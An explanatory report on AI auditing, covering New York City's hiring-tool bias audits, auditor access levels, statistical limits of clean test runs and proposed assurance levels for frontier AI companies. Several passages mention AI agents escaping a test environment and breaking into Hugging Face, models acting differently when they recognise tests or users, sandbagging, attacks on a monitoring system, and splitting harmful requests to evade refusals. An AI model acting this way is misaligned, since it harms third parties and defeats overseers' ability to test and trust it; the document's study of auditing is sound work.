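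Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more. By early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this 2% with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because much of that software may not meet the city's definition. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching because they knew of no public repository run by the city. Some employers had also posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer would have needed a saved copy of the previous year's audit.

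### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective", as DLA Piper reported. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement.

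The DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These cases were only potential because the state's auditors also had to contend with employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Still, the difference suggests that the city had missed problems it could have followed up.

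The DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants most need a regulator in these cases, because they cannot complain about a tool they don't know exists. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the DCWP agreed to adopt most of them.

In 2026 the agency gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, also describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff could help with the problems the Comptroller identified, but would not change the definition that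 lets employers exempt themselves from the law.

Federal policy may be moving in the opposite direction. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reported on a federal memo from June which argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. If federal agencies stop pursuing such cases, employers might be less afraid to publish a low ratio, but they would also have less reason to replace the tool, because Local Law 144 depends on outside pressure.

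### When the criteria miss the problem

Explicit criteria make results comparable, but an auditor can apply them correctly and still miss an important harm that they don't cover. Bias audits under Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not detect the kind of age discrimination alleged against Workday. A tool could reject almost every applicant over 50 and still have perfect ratios in its audit.

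The scoring rate can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of those are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the city's metrics for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

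They also found that counting applicants of unknown sex or race could push many tools' ratios below four-fifths. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women, and 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. Without the last group, the ratio is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 50 / 150 = 0.33 and the ratio would drop to 0.67. If all were men, both rates would be 0.40 and the ratio would be 1. The DCWP does not generally let auditors infer the missing demographics, so the true ratio may remain unknown.

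The DCWP's rules allow auditors to exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also criticise the exclusion. A percentage threshold is an odd way to address the statistical problem, because it lets an auditor leave out a group of 199 people in a pool of 10,000 applicants, which is large enough for a useful estimate, but not a group of three in a pool of 100.

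Averages over many jobs can hide differences too. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. She used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

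Galdón-Clavell, who runs an audit firm, argues that an audit like New York's would have declared this system non-discriminatory. That goes a little too far, since New York's auditors calculate ratios for the tool's own output and don't rule on whether it discriminates. But the city does not require them to separate full-time from part-time jobs, so they could easily have missed the gap. Her broader audit was also limited, because she had no data on qualifications and could not tell how much of the difference came from the software, the staff or the mix of candidates.

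Lam and colleagues accept that a criterion audit can only be as good as its requirements, and they criticise Local Law 144 for specifying how to disclose bias without requiring anyone to reduce it. They argue that lawmakers should write better requirements, and that a narrow scope lets people compare audits and see whether the method works. The research on New York supports them on scope. Largely because every auditor had to report the same ratio, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset and show what was missing from them, which nobody could do with 116 open-ended ethical reviews.

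Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues see some value in making employers measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That is a single case, and the change might not have helped applicants, since human recruiters can be biased too.

The obvious reform is to set a pass mark. The New York Civil Liberties Union wants to prohibit tools that show a disparate impact, and Wright and colleagues think that even an arbitrary minimum ratio could improve the law. But a minimum would give an employer with a ratio of 0.67 even more reason to claim that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues would therefore define covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the score.

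## What auditors need to see and how they test it

A bias auditor in New York can calculate impact ratios from a table of applicants and outcomes without examining the hiring tool. The auditor needs other evidence to find out why one group does worse, or whether next month's applicants would fare better, and most of that evidence belongs to the company under audit.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

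| Evidence | What an auditor can establish from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company planned, decided and wrote down | Whether staff followed the documents |
| Interviews | How people actually do the work, and who knew what | Whether they remember correctly and speak freely |
| Logs | What the system did in real use, if nobody has altered them | Anything the company did not record |
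| The auditor's own tests | How this version responds to the inputs the auditor tried | How it responds to other inputs |
| Re-performance of the company's tests | Whether the reported results are right | Whether the tests were worth running |
| Model internals | What information the model holds, and sometimes how it reaches an answer | Whether the auditor has read the internals correctly |
| Training data | What the model could have learned | What it did learn |

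Some of this evidence can suggest a problem but not prove it. If a hiring model's training data contain few women, an auditor has good reason to test the model for bias but has not yet found any. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that developers can train very different models on the same data, because the result also depends on the model's design, training settings and random starting point. An auditor therefore has to test the trained model to learn how the product behaves.

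Details of the training procedure can still expose a problem early. Around 2017, a Facebook formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the formula at the start could have asked Facebook to justify it, although the formula alone would not have revealed the effect. Training records can also provide evidence of developers' intentions, which matter in much of US law and cannot be determined by testing the finished model.

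*Re-performance* means the auditor repeats a test the developer has already run. It protects against a developer that runs a test 20 times and reports only the best result. But the auditor needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outsiders keep access to a version after the developer has updated the model.

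Documents are most useful to an auditor who knows which ones matter. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for the September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo argues that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". The first claim is exaggerated, because an auditor can search a million documents and may find one that contradicts a manager's account. But an engineer can point the auditor to the right file in a minute, or describe a shortcut that nobody wrote down. Chiodo also wants the audit team to include an expert for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role.

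METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic staff also answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

### Black-box access and beyond

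Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With *black-box* access, auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. They can submit a résumé and read the score.
- With *grey-box* access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- With *white-box* access, they see everything inside the model, including its *weights* (the numbers that developers adjust in training) and its *activations* (the numbers it computes while handling an input). They can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further.
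- With *outside-the-box* access, they see material about the model, such as source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. (Brundage and colleagues tie the depth of access to the level of assurance an audit aims for.)

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model has too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble, and they can easily miss a failure that only an odd string of characters triggers. With white-box access, they can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, so they can search much faster and find failures a person would be unlikely to think of.

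Black-box tests can also hide the reason for a good result. If a chatbot declines to explain how to commit a crime, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An outsider cannot tell which, and the difference matters if the filter later fails. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples, so an auditor who can fine-tune a model can look for abilities it does not normally display. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

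Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can help auditors show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's activations can be used to tell if the user is conservative or liberal. If they can't, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading activations are imperfect, so failing to find the information does not prove that it isn't there.

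*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* presents black-box access more favourably, as the minimum that every auditor should have. Black-box tests examine the actual product, cost relatively little and still work after a developer redesigns the model. An auditor can also use the same test on several companies' systems. But Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, who wrote the paper, agree that some audits need more access, so the two papers mostly differ over how much auditors should have by default.

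In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. How much the extra access helped depended on the task.

In the first task, the simulated auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than seeing the model's internals, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. A bias auditor in New York would probably gain more from another year of applicant records than from the tool's weights.

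The second task was to catch a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no decision did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they saw more of the model's internals.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. Those with 100 transcripts and the activations from one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98.

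These results support Casper and colleagues on deception, but when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped lie detectors on kinds of lies not used in training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds, access to more of the internals made the detectors worse. An auditor who relied on such a detector could therefore miss a new form of deception and still be confident in the result. The experiments were also artificial. The first two tasks used tiny models, and in the third the detectors were trained on lies that researchers had told the models to produce.

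In a more realistic exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

### The case against wider access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. The training procedure may be a developer's most valuable secret. Charnock and colleagues write that a competitor could work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Auditors may also need a version of the model without safeguards, to learn what could happen if the safeguards fail. A thief or dishonest auditor could use that version to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Finally, giving auditors access takes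 staff time to set up the systems, answer questions and supervise visitors.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. The technical remedy is a secure interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but not copy the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one. The physical remedy is to have auditors work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The legal remedy is a confidentiality agreement with penalties, as in financial auditing. Developers already accept a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

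Auditors might be able to reconstruct the weights from some of the information they request, so a company needs a way to contest particular requests. The least mature remedy is the technical one, *secure enclaves*, which are protected hardware in which each side can hide its material from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried them, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors can already work on-site. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that may see confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, if a company still refuses access without a good reason.

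Developers have begun to give outside assessors limited access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among the arrangements.

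Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have six weeks on site from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

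Auditors also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three METR researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An outside regulator might have had even less access, since *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard case of black-box access.

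### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor runs a system n times and it never fails. If it really fails in a fraction p of uses, and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a small p the solution is roughly p = 3/n. With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%, so a system that passed all 1,000 trials could still fail up to 3,000 times in a million uses.

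If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, its real failure rate may be very low or even zero. But a system that fails 0.3% of the time would also pass all 1,000 trials about once in 20 attempts, so the auditor can't rule out rates below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The auditor would need about three million clean trials to lower that bound to one failure in a million uses. A thousand trials may be plenty when the failures are a chatbot's minor factual errors, but they are very weak evidence that a potentially fatal failure is rare enough to accept.

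Even this modest conclusion depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that test inputs resemble real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI systems would admit to being AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who tested a single phrasing a thousand times would therefore learn little about how the system responds to users who word the question differently.

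The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each of them ten times. If all ten versions of a question always succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent trials, not 1,000, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.3%. The auditor must also recognise failures. If the person or program that marks the answers misses half of all failures, the bound for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

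The system, including its filters and settings, also has to stay the same, although few audits cover the whole system. The calculation describes ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, so a failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary conversations may occur every time for someone who has found the trigger. Auditors need red-teaming to look for such triggers, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from an attack that fails.

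### Models that respond to who is asking

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, but language models can often tell the two apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported that, in a study using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, leading models were surprisingly good at recognising tests.

A related problem is that a model may recognise the person it is talking to. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by Transluce in August 2026) tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks while changing the user's name, email address and occupation. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own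 behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. It received about 100 items per task for each identity.

When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. It was also 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points. The researchers found no sign that anyone had designed this or asked for it.

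They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the reasoning records they checked mentioned the user's identity. Some older models mentioned it far more often, but the newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, though their behaviour still changed. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised someone will therefore miss most cases.

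Most of the study's tasks measured what models reported about themselves or how they judged something, rather than what they did in a long piece of work. The researchers also scaled up only the tasks that showed an effect in a pilot, which excluded several with clearer right answers, so the averages probably overstate how much identity matters in general. When they repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, confidence and grades again fell, but different people had the largest effects, and Askell, who ranked first for Claude, ranked 45th.

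These findings make test results a less reliable guide to real use, but they don't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors, and a change of 0.11 points would rarely alter an audit's conclusion. Many tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An auditor who logs in with a work email address may not see exactly what a customer sees. Repeating a test under a range of identities, as Zhong and colleagues did, would reveal some of these differences, but it would not help if the task itself looks like a test.

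### Sampling real use

Chiodo proposes examining real use. He told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors have to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) offers some support, noting that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is skeptical of having people evaluate random samples of real conversations. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko.

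Both have a point, because they want to know different things. If an auditor draws 1,000 real conversations at random and finds no failures, the bound is again 0.3%, but it now applies to real users with their own phrasing and identities, which is an improvement on an artificial test. However, the sample contains only what people have already done with the system, and any failure in it has already affected someone. A sample of 1,000 would also usually miss a disaster that happens once in a million conversations. Real conversations also contain personal information, which regulators may handle under EU privacy law only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

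Before the public has used a model, auditors can sample only the developer's own use of it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example that tests of the final version could not have caught. Under a pilot that began with an announcement in November, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will examine internal use, training and tests for attempts by models to undermine the company's control. Such a review could catch some problems before release, as Steinhardt wants, using behaviour from real work, as Chiodo wants. But a company's engineers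 are not typical users, so auditors would still need to sample public use after release.

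## Levels of assurance in audits of frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish between audits that report the same result based on different evidence. For example, two auditors might both report finding no serious problem at an AI developer, even though one queried a single model for three weeks and the other spent a year reading internal files and interviewing staff.

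The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched alongside the paper in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a nonprofit think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Some of the paper's dozens of authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI developers and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

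### What the audit covers

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. If a developer says it tests every model for help with bioweapons before release, auditors would check that the tests took place, and then judge whether they were good enough under the company's own policy, the law and industry practice. Both steps would require non-public information. The proposal applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and it focuses on models whose weights the developer keeps private.

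Auditors would look at four categories of risk:

- *Intentional misuse*, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack
- *Unintended system behaviour*, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
- *Information security*, such as the theft of model weights or users' data
- *Emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

To check this list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. This is a fairly weak test, because the categories are broad and the database can't include harms that have yet to happen. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI.

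### Why one model is not enough

Most outside assessments have examined a single model. Brundage and colleagues argue that this leads to *abstraction errors*, of which they describe four kinds. In each, an auditor wrongly treats a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. For example, a developer may have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its engineers use an unreleased model that can edit the company's code.

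*Configuration drift* occurs when the settings around a model change after the audit. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 95% of those answers, so 0.5% of dangerous requests succeed. If the company later relaxes the filter to block only 80%, the success rate quadruples to 2%, even though the model has not changed.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. For example, a model might refuse to help with a harmful project but answer ten innocent-looking questions in separate chats that together provide the same help. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

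The fourth kind, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's filters. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that can't explain how it used its chips may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a model. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff cut corners under pressure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for combining these findings into an overall assessment of a company's risk. For now, a conclusion about the whole company would depend heavily on the lead auditor's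 judgement.

### The four levels

| Level | Time | Access | Main methods | What auditors could still miss | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, with the option to turn filters off; some internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
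| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; decision records; samples of logs; staff across several teams | Repeating some company tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception through compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
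| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; sites at short notice | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

If a developer claimed that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, AAL-1 auditors would spend a few weeks trying to get such help from the model. If they failed, they could report that they had found no evidence against the claim. They would rely largely on what the company told them about how it trained the model and what other models it has.

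AAL-2 auditors would also repeat some of the company's tests. They would look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and ask staff whether the company had followed its release procedure. But they would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors would try to rule out most deception, partly by checking how the company used its computing power. For example, if a developer has 100,000 chips and its records account for 95% of their use over 90 days, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. That limits how large a secretly trained model could be, though it doesn't prove that the developer trained one.

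AAL-4 auditors would not trust the records either. They would inspect chips for tampering, offer rewards to whistleblowers and have separate teams check each other's results. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on common AI safety rules.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, mainly because auditors would have to show that nothing important was missing from what they saw. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and no sample of documents would reveal it. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic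 method that lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, could help, but they still take too much computation to use at scale.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the lower of the two levels in professional auditing, and its conclusion takes the same negative form. An AAL-2 auditor can make some positive statements, for instance that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The two scales measure different things, so AAL-2 is not equivalent to reasonable assurance.

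In professional auditing, the level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is about a given claim. The AALs combine this with how much of the company the auditor examined. BABL AI could seek reasonable assurance about a short list of Harver's statements without looking at the rest of the business, whereas an AAL-3 audit has to cover almost everything a developer does. An intensive study of one safeguard therefore does not clearly fit any AAL. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

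### Audits since the paper

Brundage and colleagues cite METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as an early example of AAL-1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and assessed the argument.

METR later disagreed with Anthropic, finding in May 2026 that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Among other things, the reviewers criticized the sample size and framing of a survey on model use that Anthropic had cited as evidence.

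In June, METR (2026) published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that shows how little auditors can conclude from brief access. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test illustrates a problem Krywko reported on, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

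Other assessments have gone deeper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The exercise was probably more useful than another three weeks of questioning a chatbot, but it covered only a small part of one company.

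The clearest step beyond AAL-1 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

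The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length, interviews and internal data. But METR focused on the pace of research and did not set out to establish whether Anthropic's safeguards against misuse or theft work. The assessment is therefore best seen as AAL-2 work on one topic rather than an AAL-2 audit of the company.

Readers also have less reason for confidence than METR does, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check that material. METR had full access to it and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general point in its title.

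None of these assessments comes close to AAL-3, in which auditors stay for years and can examine any decision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what may be the closest arrangement, in which a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

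### When a finding should lapse

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. This finding was almost four months old when it was published, and it did not automatically apply to any models Anthropic had built since.

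Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach assumptions, called *validity conditions*, to each conclusion. Conditions for the cyberattack finding might include the model version, the filter settings and the tools the model can use. If the developer let the model run its own code, the finding would lapse until an auditor had reviewed the change. The finding would still hold if the developer only changed the website's colour scheme.

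They would also match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change:

- Once or twice a year for governance, safety culture and other things that change slowly
- After each major event, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident
- Continuously, with automated monitoring, for settings and the behaviour of the live product

Intermediate changes to a model are the hardest to judge. For example, a retrained model might solve 43% of a set of hacking tasks instead of 40%. If an auditor treated every such change as material, they would have to suspend findings constantly, and people might start to ignore the suspensions. But an auditor who waited for a jump of 20 points could miss a series of small improvements that add up to a dangerous ability. A sensible precaution is to compare each version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Brundage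 and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a threshold, while financial auditors have established ways of deciding which errors are material.

Auditors also have to find out when something has changed. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to announce changes in advance, but a company may not realise that a small adjustment matters. Researchers are developing ways to detect altered weights by querying a model from outside. They have done little work on detecting changes to filters or to a developer's standing instructions to a model, although these can change much more often than weights.

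### Objections

The most basic difficulty is that, as Brundage and colleagues concede, no set of safety criteria for frontier AI is both widely accepted and detailed enough for auditors to apply. They propose combining companies' own policies with laws, international standards and industry practice, and asking experts to fill the gaps. But existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy, without specifying much of what it must contain. An auditor could therefore establish with very high assurance that a company follows a weak policy.

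In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (BABL AI, 2026), Brown argues that the field has a framework but lacks the right content for it. This seems largely right, since a new set of levels can't establish how much risk is acceptable. For example, in its review of the July models, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More access might help settle whether they had, but someone still has to decide where the threshold should be and what the company must do when a model crosses it.

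Cost is a less serious objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums would burden a small developer more, and any company would also have to give up staff time and risk leaks. Brundage and colleagues reply that lower levels are adequate where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm, and that automation may reduce the price. They also worry that if audits stay optional, careful companies will bear costs that careless ones avoid. They suggest, among other remedies, that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, though some frontier developers don't sell to governments.

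A shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. METR took part in every assessment described above, which suggests that developers still depend on a very small pool of auditors. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hire specialist subcontractors, and propose an accreditation programme that would train academics to take part. This could increase the supply of technical skills fairly quickly, but experience of how a frontier developer works would take longer to build because few people outside the companies have it.

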